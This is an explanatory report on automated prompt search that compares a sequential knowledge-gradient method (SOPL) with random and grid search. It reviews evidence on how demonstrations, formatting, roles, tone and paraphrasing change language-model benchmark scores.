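# Automated prompt search: sequential experimental design compared with random and grid search

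## Choosing a prompt as a search problem

A prompt is the text a language model receives before it answers. The same model's score on a task can vary considerably with the prompt. In automated prompt search, also known as automatic prompt optimisation, a program looks for good wording by testing candidate prompts on questions with known answers, comparing their scores and keeping one.

*A Sequential Optimal Learning Approach to Automated Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Moazeni and Klabjan, 2025) illustrates the parts of a prompt with a task in which the model receives the names of two animals and must return the larger one. For the input "cougar, flea", the correct output is "cougar". An instruction describes the task, for example "choose the larger animal". A demonstration is an example input with its correct output, such as "koala, snail" with the answer "koala", placed in the prompt before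 the real question. A prompt can contain both, and often includes other material, such as a role for the model to play or a rule about the format of the answer.

Demonstrations leave the task implicit. A reader given only the input "cougar, flea" and the output "cougar" could infer that the answer is the larger animal, the first word, the longer word or the word that comes first in the alphabet. *Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022), which includes this task, found that five demonstrations usually resolve such ambiguity. An instruction states the task outright, but a model may interpret the words differently from a person. When Honovich and colleagues asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, to write an instruction for producing antonyms, 60% of its attempts read "Reverse the input". A person might understand that as reversing the meaning,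 but the model asked to carry out the instruction reversed the letters.

A failure like that is hard to spot by reading the prompt. Honovich and colleagues therefore scored each instruction by giving it to a model with held-out inputs and averaging the results. Later search methods rely on the same test. Even prompts that look interchangeable can score differently on it. Zehle, Heiß and colleagues (2025), in *promptolution*, show two prompts for grade-school maths problems that both mention working in several steps and ask for the final answer between the same markers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, answered 37.6% of the test questions correctly with one prompt and 53.8% with the other.

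### The formal problem

Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection*, give a clean statement of the problem, which needs only small changes here. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of candidate prompts. The model takes a prompt $p$ and a question $x$ and returns an output $h_p(x)$. A score function $s$ compares that output with the correct answer $y$; under exact match, the score is 1 if the two agree and 0 if they do not. The aim is to find the prompt with the highest expected score over all the questions that the task could pose:

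$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\, s(y, h_p(x)) \,\right]$$

Nobody can compute this expectation, because nobody has all the questions. What the searcher has is a validation set of $V$ questions with known answers, and the average score over them:

$$\hat{f}(p) = \frac{1}{V} \sum_{i=1}^{V} s(y_i, h_p(x_i))$$

This average is the validation score of the prompt, and computing it on all $V$ questions is one full evaluation. (Schneider and colleagues minimise an error instead of maximising a score, which selects the same prompt under exact match.) The validation score is only an estimate of the prompt's true accuracy, because the questions are a sample and a model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. For a prompt with a true accuracy of 60%, a validation set of 100 questions gives a standard error of about five percentage points from sampling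 alone.

Schneider and colleagues keep the model frozen and change only the prompt. They treat the model as a black box, sending text in and getting text out without access to its parameters, gradients or token probabilities. Many users of commercial models have the same limited access because they use a paid interface. This restriction excludes any method that follows gradients towards a better prompt. Taken strictly, it also excludes scoring prompts by the log probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, one of two score functions that Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) tried in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. They had hoped that this score would give a finer signal than right or wrong when most candidate prompts are poor.

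The search also has a budget, which is the number of full evaluations, or the equivalent number of model calls, that it may use. When the budget runs out, the search must return a single prompt, and success is measured by that prompt's accuracy on a test set of questions not used in the search. The prompt's validation score is unsuitable for this purpose because the search chose the prompt for having a high one. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues set aside 10 examples as demonstrations, up to 100 for validation and, for most tasks, 100 for the test, and they allowed 30 full evaluations.

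### The search loop

Prompt search methods repeatedly propose a prompt, evaluate it and record the result, and they choose one at the end. In Wang and colleagues' version, a round on the animal task runs as follows.

1. The program picks one setting for each adjustable aspect of the prompt, such as which five demonstrations to show. From these settings it builds a meta-prompt, a prompt that asks a model to write an instruction. The model might reply with "choose the larger animal".
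2. The program combines this instruction with each of the 100 validation inputs in turn, sends each combination to the model and compares the outputs with the correct answers. If 71 of them match, the validation score is 0.71.
3. It stores the score, and if this is the best so far it stores the instruction as well.
4. After 30 rounds it returns the instruction with the highest validation score, and the researchers run that instruction on the test set.

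Other methods carry out the steps differently. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* describes a method that generates a pool of instructions at the start, scores them on a random part of the data, and drops the weaker ones before evaluating the rest further. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that runs the current prompt on a training set, collects the questions the model got wrong, and shows the prompt and the failures to a second model, which writes revised versions. The program uses a separate validation set to choose which version to keep. It repeats this for at most three rounds and uses the test set only after the search ends.

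For this report, the most important difference between the methods is how they choose which prompts to evaluate. Random search evaluates configurations (complete sets of choices, one for each aspect of the prompt) drawn at random, and keeps the best. Grid search evaluates every combination of a fixed list of choices. A sequential design uses the results so far to decide what to evaluate next. A random or grid search can therefore run all its evaluations at the same time, while a strictly sequential one has to wait for each score before choosing the next prompt.

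### What an evaluation costs

Thirty full evaluations on 100 questions take 3,000 model calls, plus one or two calls per prompt to write the instruction. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) recorded the price and delay of calls to recent models, each containing one chess position and a short instruction. Scaled up to 3,000 calls, their figures are:

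| Model | Price of 1,000 calls | Price of 3,000 calls | Seconds per call | 3,000 calls one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | $0.07 | $0.21 | 1.1 | 55 minutes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | $0.17 | $0.51 | 0.7 | 34 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | $1.68 | $5.03 | 86.2 | 72 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.92 | $5.76 | 20.9 | 17 hours |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $9.16 | $27.49 | 5.9 | 5 hours |

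Most of the spread comes from how much text the model writes before it answers. Muse Spark produced over 8,000 tokens (word fragments) per call, while Flash Lite produced 14. The waiting times are a worst case, since even a sequential search can send all 100 questions of an evaluation at once.

At these prices, money rarely limits a search. Lesort and colleagues ran six search methods on eight models for about $800 in total, and Zehle and colleagues capped each search at a million tokens, which cost less than $0.15 with the model they used. The cost grows with the size of the validation set. Schneider and colleagues had 1,319 validation questions for their maths task, so their budget of 25 full evaluations came to 32,975 calls. They measured the budget in calls because that unit is comparable across models.

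Evaluations become scarce when scoring each output takes a lot of time or money. Wang and colleagues give the example of medical research in which professionals must judge what the model wrote. At one minute per answer, 3,000 answers would take 50 hours of a specialist's time, and few projects could arrange that more than once. Tasks that need a working software environment for every attempt, or a second model as judge, fall between expert review and simple automatic scoring. Wang and colleagues did not test their method under such conditions. Their experiments used GPT-3.5 and tasks that a program can score automatically, with a self-imposed limit of 30 evaluations. When scoring is that easy, a searcher who is unhappy with the result of 30 evaluations can often run 300, so choosing the next prompt cleverly helps less.

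### Why measurement needs a search

Prompt search began as a way to improve applications, but it also matters for interpreting test scores. A score shows how a model did with one prompt, and the model might do better with another. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a benchmark score as a noisy mixture of the model's ability, the prompt template, the decoding strategy and the rule for extracting the answer. In the maths example above, Llama 3.3 70B reached 53.8% with the better of the two prompts that Zehle and colleagues compared. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports 85.1% for the same model on the same benchmark, using the standard prompt of HELM, a widely used evaluation framework. The two set-ups probably differ in more than wording, so the prompt may not explain the whole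 gap, but both scores depend on the set-up as well as the model's ability at arithmetic.

The choice of prompt also affects comparisons between models. Aali and colleagues tested six models on seven benchmarks with five ways of prompting. Taking the best of the five for each model raised average accuracy by about six points and changed the order of the models on five of the benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% under the standard prompt. It trailed by 78.4% to 80.6% when each model had its best prompt. These results slightly overstate the gain, because the same test scores were used both to pick the best prompts and to measure the improvement. Most of the gain also came from asking the models to reason step by step, which needs no search. That change raised average accuracy from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the two search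 methods in the study brought it only to 66.3%.

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, optimised the instruction separately for each of five models. Across eight datasets, the models' rankings before and after optimisation had an average correlation of only 0.23 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order). They ran each optimisation once and ranked only five models, so chance may account for some of the change in order.

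The wording of the question also matters. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, kept the instructions fixed and rephrased the questions without changing their meaning. For the median model, the outcome depended on the phrasing for 37% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and for 55% in TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. In 11 of 12 controlled comparisons, rewording a question changed the outcome more often than repeating it did.

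Getting a model to show the most it can do is usually called elicitation. It matters especially in tests for dangerous abilities, where a weak prompt could make a model look safer than it is. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists carefully crafted prompts among the ways to avoid underestimating a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must use elicitation methods, such as prompt engineering, that keep such underestimates to a minimum.

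Searching for the best prompt suits only some measurements. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) separates average performance from the upper bound of what a system can accomplish, and prompt search is a tool for the second. Someone who wants to know what ordinary users will experience needs the spread of scores over reasonable prompts, because the score from a single default prompt may fall anywhere in that spread. For models that turn text into numerical vectors, *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found published scores near the bottom of the range in some cases and near the top in others. A search also never establishes the upper bound itself, because a model that fails with 30 prompts might succeed with another.

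### From hand-written prompts to search

Until about 2022, people wrote most effective prompts by hand, through trial and error. Many automatic methods needed the model's gradients, which became impractical as models grew and became accessible only through commercial interfaces. In May 2022, Honovich and colleagues showed that a large model could write a usable instruction from a few demonstrations. That November, Zhou and colleagues used this ability in Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a search method that generates many instructions and selects among them by score.

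Later work developed both the generation and the selection of prompts. EvoPrompt generates new prompts by having a language model mutate and recombine good ones, as an evolutionary algorithm would. TRIPLE selects from a pool of candidates by dividing a fixed budget among them and dropping the weak ones early. Schneider and colleagues point out that many generation methods produce a large pool before picking one prompt, so efficient selection is useful to them too. Selection also resembles the older machine learning problem of tuning a learning algorithm's settings, where random and grid search have long been the standard baselines and sequential designs the more elaborate alternative.

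No single experiment in this literature compares sequential design, random search and grid search on equal terms. In the main study of the sequential rule known as the knowledge gradient, Wang and colleagues compared it with EvoPrompt, TRIPLE and two simpler sequential rules, but not with random or grid search over their own prompt features. Schneider and colleagues did include random search, but they used a different sequential method, a fixed pool of 250 prompts and other models. Any comparison of the three approaches therefore has to draw on several experiments that differ in their tasks, models and budgets.

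## Describing a prompt by its features

A search program can only try prompts it can describe. In *SOPL*, the published version of the knowledge-gradient study, Wang, Moazeni and Klabjan (2025) describe each candidate prompt by five features. They call the whole method sequential optimal prompt learning (SOPL).

| Prompt feature | What the search can choose | Number of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The wording of the meta-prompt | 4 |
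| Demonstrations | A set of five input-output examples | 20 |
| Roles | A pair such as professor and PhD student, mom and kid, or chef and sous chef | 9 |
| Paraphrasing | Off or on | 2 |
| Tone | A word such as clear, technical, rude or humorous, or no word at all | 19 |

A configuration takes one choice from each row, which gives 4 × 20 × 9 × 2 × 19 = 27,360 possible configurations. A budget of 30 full evaluations covers about one in 900 of them.

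The search covers only 20 demonstration sets, a small sample of those possible. Each set contains five of the ten examples that the researchers reserved for demonstrations, which allow 252 different groups of five, or 30,240 if order matters. The search also has no separate setting for order, so it cannot keep a good set and rearrange it.

### From a configuration to an instruction

A statistical model needs numbers to work with. Numbering the tones from 1 to 19 would impose an order and distances between them that mean nothing. One-hot encoding avoids this by giving every choice its own variable, which is 1 if the configuration uses that choice and 0 otherwise. SOPL's features need 4 + 20 + 9 + 2 + 19 = 54 such variables. Take the configuration with the first template, the third set of demonstrations, the roles "I" and "friend", no paraphrasing and the tone "clear". Its vector is

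$$x = (\underbrace{1,0,0,0}_{\text{template}},\ \underbrace{0,0,1,0,\dots,0}_{\text{demonstrations}},\ \underbrace{0,0,0,0,0,1,0,0,0}_{\text{roles}},\ \underbrace{1,0}_{\text{paraphrasing}},\ \underbrace{0,1,0,\dots,0}_{\text{tone}})$$

Every valid vector has exactly one 1 in each block. This rule is needed because 54 zero-one variables have about 18 quadrillion combinations, and only 27,360 of them describe a configuration. Users can add their own rules in the same form. For instance, a user who doesn't want the mother to be rude could require that the variables for "rude" and "mom and kid" add up to at most 1.

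The program then turns the vector into text:

1. It inserts the five demonstrations into the first template and fills the template's slots with "I", "friend" and "clear". The result is the meta-prompt.
2. GPT-3.5 answers the meta-prompt with an instruction, such as "choose the larger animal".
3. If paraphrasing is on, it makes a second request, asking GPT-3.5 to reword the instruction in the chosen tone and to specify who is giving it to whom. In the example paraphrasing is off, so the program skips this step.

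When the program scores the instruction, the model that answers the questions receives only that instruction and an input, not the demonstrations or the meta-prompt. A role or tone can therefore affect the score only by changing the instruction that GPT-3.5 writes. The program uses both features twice when paraphrasing is on, so their effect may depend on that setting.

The same configuration can also yield different instructions, since a language model may produce different outputs for the same request. One run might give "choose the larger animal" and the next "name the animal that weighs more". The validation score measures only one of these instructions, so it is a noisy estimate of the configuration's quality. The program also has to store the winning instruction itself, because generating it again from the vector could produce a worse one.

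### Demonstrations and their order

Wang and colleagues picked features that earlier studies had linked to changes in a model's output. In most research on these features, the demonstrations, role or tone are given directly to the model that answers, so the findings apply to SOPL only indirectly, but they do show which features are generally worth searching over.

Both the choice of demonstrations and their order can change a prompt's score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, cite work from 2021 in which GPT-3's accuracy changed by tens of percentage points when only the order changed. Their own experiment measured the two effects separately. For each task, they drew ten sets of demonstrations, arranged each set in ten orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test questions. Across 15 models, the average standard deviation in accuracy was 2.3 percentage points when the set changed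 and 2.0 when the order changed. With a standard deviation of two points, the best and worst of ten prompts typically differ by about six points, and some of that gap will be specific to the 500 questions. Larger models tended to vary less, but GPT-5 nano was an exception, with standard deviations of 2.3 points for order and 2.0 for choice.

Li and colleagues also showed that a search can exploit this variation. They compared up to 128 orders on a development set, which serves as a validation set. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach 98% of the accuracy of the best order in hindsight, and development sets larger than about 250 questions gave little further improvement. However, the best order for one set of maths problems did no better than a random order on another.

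Adding demonstrations is a less reliable way to improve a prompt. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, GPT-4o mini averaged 74.5% over six tasks with no demonstrations, 76.9% with 100, 77.8% with 200 and 76.9% with 300. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the model scored highest with none.

### Formatting and FormatSpread

The largest recorded effects come from changes that a person would hardly notice. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the capitalisation of labels such as "Passage" in prompts, the separators after them, the spacing between fields and the numbering style. On one stereotype classification task, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

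Their tool, FormatSpread, estimates the gap between the best and worst format for a task. A hand-written grammar generates formats with the same meaning, and the tool then treats them as a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after a gambler who must divide a limited number of pulls among slot machines with unknown payouts. Suppose format $i$ has produced $S_i$ correct answers to $N_i$ questions so far. FormatSpread represents what it knows about the format's accuracy by the distribution

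$$\text{Beta}(\alpha_i + S_i,\ \beta_i + N_i - S_i)$$

where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ express the starting assumptions. In each round it draws one value from every format's distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's counts. This is a simple form of Thompson sampling. Uncertain formats sometimes produce high draws and so get a chance, while formats that have clearly failed rarely do. Halfway through the budget the tool switches to the lowest draws and looks for the worst format, reusing the results it already has.

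Sclar and colleagues tested the method with 320 formats and batches of 20 questions, on tasks of 1,000 questions each. With 51,200 model calls, about a sixth of the number needed to score every format in full, Thompson sampling came within one percentage point of the true gap. Dividing the calls equally among the formats came within four points. Another bandit rule, which adds a bonus to the observed accuracy of little-tested formats, was off by 11 points, so a sequential design can do worse than an even split.

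The study suggests that features may be poor predictors of a prompt's accuracy. FormatSpread learns about each format separately and does not use a result for one to estimate the accuracy of similar formats. A feature-based search is meant to do better by learning, for example, that a certain separator tends to help. Sclar and colleagues checked whether single choices predicted accuracy across 500 random formats per task. For separators, at least two choices gave clearly different accuracies in 43% of the tasks, by the looser of their two criteria. For capitalisation the share was 3%, and for two of the other aspects it was zero. They also tested sequences of two small changes, and accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what chance would produce. SOPL's features are broader than separators and capitalisation, so they may predict scores better,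 but the SOPL paper does not report a test of this kind.

The models in that study were Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5, and the effect varied even among these. For GPT-3.5, the median gap between the best and worst format was 6.4 points, but the largest was 56. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML prompts. GPT-4 was sensitive to format, though less so than GPT-3.5, and no format was best everywhere. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested five ways of wrapping a question on four models, using 140,000 responses. Sensitivity differed sharply between the models, and much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether the scoring program could read the answer. A search that improves such a score may only have found a prompt that makes the model answer in a form the program can read.

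A related question is whether the format of the answer matters. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a benchmark in which most closed models lost little or nothing when they had to reply in a structured format, and a causal analysis that found no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

### Roles

Prompt guides have long advised users to tell the model that it is an expert. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested this advice on nine open models and 27 tasks. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks. However, when Gemma 2 27B played a specialist in a very narrow field, it did worse on 22% of the tasks and better on half as many. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, did more damage. They lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the most extreme case, but this figure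 is for the worst of several names or colours, so it overstates the usual effect.

Studies from 2026 are no more encouraging about accuracy. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, every version of an expert role lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the shortest did the least harm. On MT-Bench, which grades open-ended replies, detailed expert roles helped in five of eight categories. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* compared four ways of prompting on 1,140 open-ended questions and found only small overall differences, with larger changes in style than in capability. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* reviews earlier work and describes the effects on benchmark accuracy as often small, uneven and hard to predict.

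The clearest null result concerns reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts. The first was the bare question, the second cast the model as an instructor with a perfect score and laid out a method for reaching the answer, and the third asked for only a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and the differences for Claude Opus 4 were just as small. With scores this close to the maximum, a better prompt had little room to help, although a bad one could still have hurt. The two smallest models scored around 60%, which left room for improvement, but they showed no significant differences either. Their results were too variable for Ku to rule out an effect of two points.

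In Ku's results, one of the small models scored 53.2% with the bare question and 70.1% with the letter-only prompt on a separate test of 77 questions, a statistically significant difference. On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2% and 62.7%. SOPL's validation sets have at most 100 questions, so a gap like the one on the smaller test can easily lead it to pick the wrong prompt.

Unlike the roles in these studies, SOPL's roles come in pairs, one giving the instruction and one receiving it, and none describes the answering model as an expert.

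### Paraphrase and tone

The evidence for paraphrase is thinner. Wang and colleagues included it because earlier studies had found that prompts reworded by a language model performed better. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that later models depend less on carefully chosen examples but can still be sensitive to phrasing. Faghih and colleagues' results on reworded questions also suggest this sensitivity. Such sensitivity means that a paraphrase may change a score, but it gives no reason to expect an improvement on average. Paraphrase can still be useful in a search because the program can keep the versions that happen to work.

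Tone has attracted more attention than its effects seem to justify. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) asked GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, ten times each. Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones, a gap of two questions out of 50. Their significance test compared the ten runs, so it shows that the gap is repeatable on those 50 questions but provides little evidence about others.

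In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) borrowed the same kind of polite and rude openings and tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from six subjects. Where tone made a difference, rudeness usually lowered scores, by about three points on philosophy questions for the GPT and Llama models. But only four of the 54 single-subject comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about three. Gemini showed no significant effect. The two studies give little reason to expect the tone setting to matter much when the model answers directly.

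A feature's effect may also differ in direction between tasks. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, examined the successive prompts that three automatic optimisers wrote for models including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1. They had GPT-4o rate each prompt on 12 features, such as politeness, clarity and the use of demonstrations, and compared changes in these ratings with changes in accuracy. Only two of the 60 associations between a feature and a task type remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Both were in tasks that require following a sequence of steps, where redundant text was associated with a loss of about six points and instructions to monitor one's own reasoning with a gain of about six. Several weaker associations changed sign between task types. The data are observational, and the optimisers often changed several things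 at once, but the results suggest that a search should learn the value of each feature separately for each task.

### All five features against one

A feature with a weak average effect can still be useful, because a search needs only one good combination. To test whether the longer list of features helps, Wang and colleagues ran the same search with a standard meta-prompt from Honovich and colleagues, varying only which of 20 sets of demonstrations it used. They again allowed 30 full evaluations. Over 13 tasks with 20 repetitions each, the average test score was 0.5385 with demonstrations alone and 0.6281 with all five features.

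| Task | Demonstrations only | All five features |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 0.197 | 0.509 |
| Finding a rhyme | 0.407 | 0.661 |
| Telling a cause from its effect | 0.578 | 0.826 |
| Finding a synonym | 0.149 | 0.302 |
| Average of the other nine tasks | 0.630 | 0.652 |

Four tasks account for more than four fifths of the gain. On each of them, the difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The extra features added about two points on average on the other nine tasks.

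The lower figure, 0.5385, is close to what a grid search over one feature would give, because 30 evaluations are enough to try all 20 sets of demonstrations and repeat ten of them. Even a perfect rule for choosing the next prompt could have improved it only a little. The experiment therefore compares a nearly complete search of a small space with a sparse search of a large one. The sparse search scored higher, which is good evidence for including more features. The experiment does not show how much the knowledge gradient contributed, because 30 random configurations from the large space might also have beaten 0.5385. It also does not show which feature helped, because Wang and colleagues did not remove the features one at a time. A better template alone could account for much of the gain.

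### Other ways to describe a prompt

Features are one of several ways to set up the search space, and the choice limits what a search can find.

| Description | What the search can reach | Readability of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt features | Any instruction that a model writes in response to a listed configuration | Plain text, with known settings behind it |
| Fixed pool of texts | Only the prompts in the pool | Plain text |
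| Embeddings | Points between and beyond known prompts | Numbers, which need translating back into text |
| Free rewriting | Almost any text that a model can produce | Plain text, with no record of which property mattered |

A fixed pool of candidate prompts, as in APE and TRIPLE, is the simplest option. Wang and colleagues point out that a pool is a special case of their set-up, with one variable for each candidate. The candidates then have no features in common, so a score for one gives no information about the others, and a larger pool needs more evaluations. In SOPL, two configurations with the same tone and template have two of their five 1s in the same positions, so a result for one can inform the prediction for the other.

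Embeddings are long lists of numbers that a model uses to represent text. They place similar prompts near each other without anyone having to name the similarities. According to Wang and colleagues, methods that search the embedding space need access to a model's internals, so they do not work on a black box. The results can also be hard to read. Sclar and colleagues note that gradient-guided methods often produce unnatural text, and that other researchers have studied how to interpret prompts that exist only as numbers.

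Free rewriting methods such as EvoPrompt search the widest range of prompts and can find a useful sentence that no list of features would have contained. But they mostly improve existing prompts in small steps, and Sclar and colleagues' results on formatting suggest that small steps do not always lead to a better prompt. It is also hard to tell afterwards which changes helped. When Gong and Wen compared GPT-4o's ratings of rewritten prompts with simple measures such as word counts, they found only 7 of the 19 correlations they expected.

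To describe prompts by their features, someone has to decide in advance what might matter. Wang and colleagues call this a limitation of SOPL and suggest that a language model could draft the list of choices for each feature. Their list has 19 tones but no option for asking the model to reason step by step, the change that produced most of the improvement in Aali and colleagues' tests. SOPL can find that change only if GPT-3.5 happens to write it into an instruction.

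## How random and grid search sample the prompts

Random search and grid search both fix their list of prompts without using any scores. With SOPL's five features and a budget of 30 full evaluations, random search runs as follows.

1. For each feature, the program picks one choice at random, giving every choice the same probability. The five picks form a configuration. If the configuration breaks one of the user's rules, the program discards it and draws again.
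2. It turns the configuration into an instruction and computes the validation score.
3. It repeats this until it has 30 scores, then returns the instruction with the highest one.

Grid search starts with a decision by the user.

1. The user writes a short list of choices for each feature.
2. The program forms every combination of the listed choices.
3. It evaluates them all and returns the instruction with the highest validation score.

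The size of a grid is the product of the lengths of its lists, so it grows quickly. Two choices for each of five features already make 32 prompts, which is over the budget. A grid of everything in SOPL's lists would take 27,360 full evaluations, or about 2.7 million model calls with 100 validation questions. At the prices Lesort and colleagues recorded, those calls would cost about $190 with GPT-4o Mini and about $25,000 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. A complete grid is affordable for some cheap models, but the scores used to choose the best prompt would still be noisy.

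### What 30 random draws can find

Suppose for now that each validation score equals the prompt's true accuracy. Thirty draws cover 0.11% of the 27,360 configurations, which sounds hopeless. But the chance of success depends on how common good configurations are, and hardly at all on how many configurations exist. If a share $q$ of them is good, one draw misses with probability $1-q$, and $N$ draws include at least one good configuration with probability

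$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

Thirty independent random draws have a $1 - 0.95^{30} = 78.5\%$ chance of including at least one configuration from the top 5%. The chance would be the same for a space of 27 million configurations.

This result is about rank, and converting it to a score requires an assumption about how scores are distributed. If they are roughly normal, the best of 30 random configurations is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. On a task where configurations average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, random search would reach about 70%.

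| Random draws | Chance of one in the top 5% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Average height of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% | 1.54 |
| 30 | 78.5% | 26% | 3% | 2.04 |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% | 2.51 |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% | 2.88 |

Under the same assumption, the best of all 27,360 configurations would lie about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean. Thirty draws would therefore achieve about half of the possible improvement over an average prompt, and increasing the number of draws to 300 would add less than one more standard deviation.

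Real prompt scores do not have to follow a normal distribution. In *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, Hintze (2025) tested two large sets of prompts that asked Llama 3.2 models to spot errors in short statements. The first set was a complete grid of 1,024 prompts, made by inserting every combination of ten error types into a fixed sentence that told the model what to pay attention to. Their accuracies clustered tightly around 0.5. The second set held 1,000 prompts that a program had varied to make them as different as possible. Their accuracies ran from near zero to over 0.6, with several peaks. Most of the extra spread was below 0.5, so the variety mainly added bad prompts. The experiment also shows that a complete grid can still produce a narrow range of results, because it contains only combinations of the options the user listed.

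Wang and colleagues scored 100 random configurations of SOPL's features on each task, more than three times the budget of their main experiment. They could have used these scores to show the distribution for those features, but they only calculated how much accuracy varied relative to its average. They did not report how the best configuration performed on the test set.

Random search is good enough when many configurations score close to the best one. It fails when good configurations are very rare, which can happen when a good prompt needs several particular choices at once. If a task needs one particular tone out of 19, 30 draws have an 80% chance of including it. If the task also needs one particular set of demonstrations out of 20, only one configuration in 380 works, and the chance falls to 7.6%. If it needs one particular template out of four as well, the chance falls to 2%. To have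 a 95% chance of finding the right pair of tone and demonstrations, the search would need more than 1,100 draws.

### How many choices each search sees

A grid of 30 prompts could combine five tones, three sets of demonstrations and two templates, with the roles and paraphrasing fixed. Thirty random draws include far more of the choices for each feature. If a feature has $k$ choices, 30 draws include an average of $k\,(1-(1-1/k)^{30})$ different ones.

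| Prompt feature | Choices available | Seen by the grid | Seen by 30 random draws, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 19 | 5 | 15.2 |
| Demonstrations | 20 | 3 | 15.7 |
| Roles | 9 | 1 | 8.7 |
| Template | 4 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Paraphrasing | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |

Suppose only the tone matters, and one tone is much better than the rest, but the user doesn't know which. The grid has a 26% chance of including that tone, and random search has an 80% chance. If the result depends on the right pair of tone and demonstrations, the grid covers 3.9% of the pairs and random search covers 7.6%. If the template matters as well, random search loses its advantage because both methods cover about 2% of the combinations.

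A user who knows which tones tend to work can improve these odds by including those tones in the grid. The grid tests each of its five tones six times, with different demonstrations and templates, while random search tests each tone once or twice. Repetition gives a better estimate of a tone's effect, but it uses evaluations that could have gone to untested tones.

To improve the coverage of random search, the program can shuffle the list of tones and use every tone once before repeating any, and do the same for the other features. Thirty prompts then include all 19 tones and all 20 sets of demonstrations. This hardly improves the coverage of pairs, since 30 prompts can include at most 30 of the 380 pairings of a tone with a set of demonstrations.

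### Bergstra and Bengio's argument

The best-known case for random search comes from the older problem of tuning a learning algorithm's settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, considered a function of two settings in which only one has much effect:

$$f(x_1, x_2) \approx g(x_1)$$

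They called this a low effective dimension. A grid of nine trials tests the important setting at three values, three times each, while nine random trials test it at nine different values, without anyone having to know beforehand which setting is important.

Bergstra and Bengio then compared the two methods by tuning seven settings of neural networks on eight sets of images. Earlier researchers had tuned the same kind of network with grids averaging 100 trials. Random searches of eight trials matched or beat those grids. A statistical model fitted to the results suggested that only one to four of the seven settings mattered for any one set of images. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important settings differed between sets, so a grid designed for one set could have been wrong for another.

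Random search is not always better than grid search. In a simulation, Bergstra and Bengio used both to look for a target that filled 1% of a space with three or five dimensions. When the target was equally wide in every direction, some grids found it more reliably than random search did. When it was long and thin, so that some dimensions hardly mattered, random search was more reliable than every grid, because several points in a grid tended to hit or miss the target together. Random search had mixed results with deep belief networks, an older type of neural network with up to 32 settings in this experiment. Compared with experts who had used an average of 41 trials, random search with 128 trials gave worse results on three sets of images, similar results on four and better results on one. The experts had combined small grids with manual adjustments as the results came in, which amounts to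 an informal sequential design.

Part of this applies to prompts. Most of the settings in the neural network experiments were numbers, so each random trial tested a new value. But a list of tones is finite, and 30 random draws repeat some of them, so they include 15 different tones instead of 30. For a feature with only two choices, such as paraphrasing, random search has no advantage over a grid that includes both.

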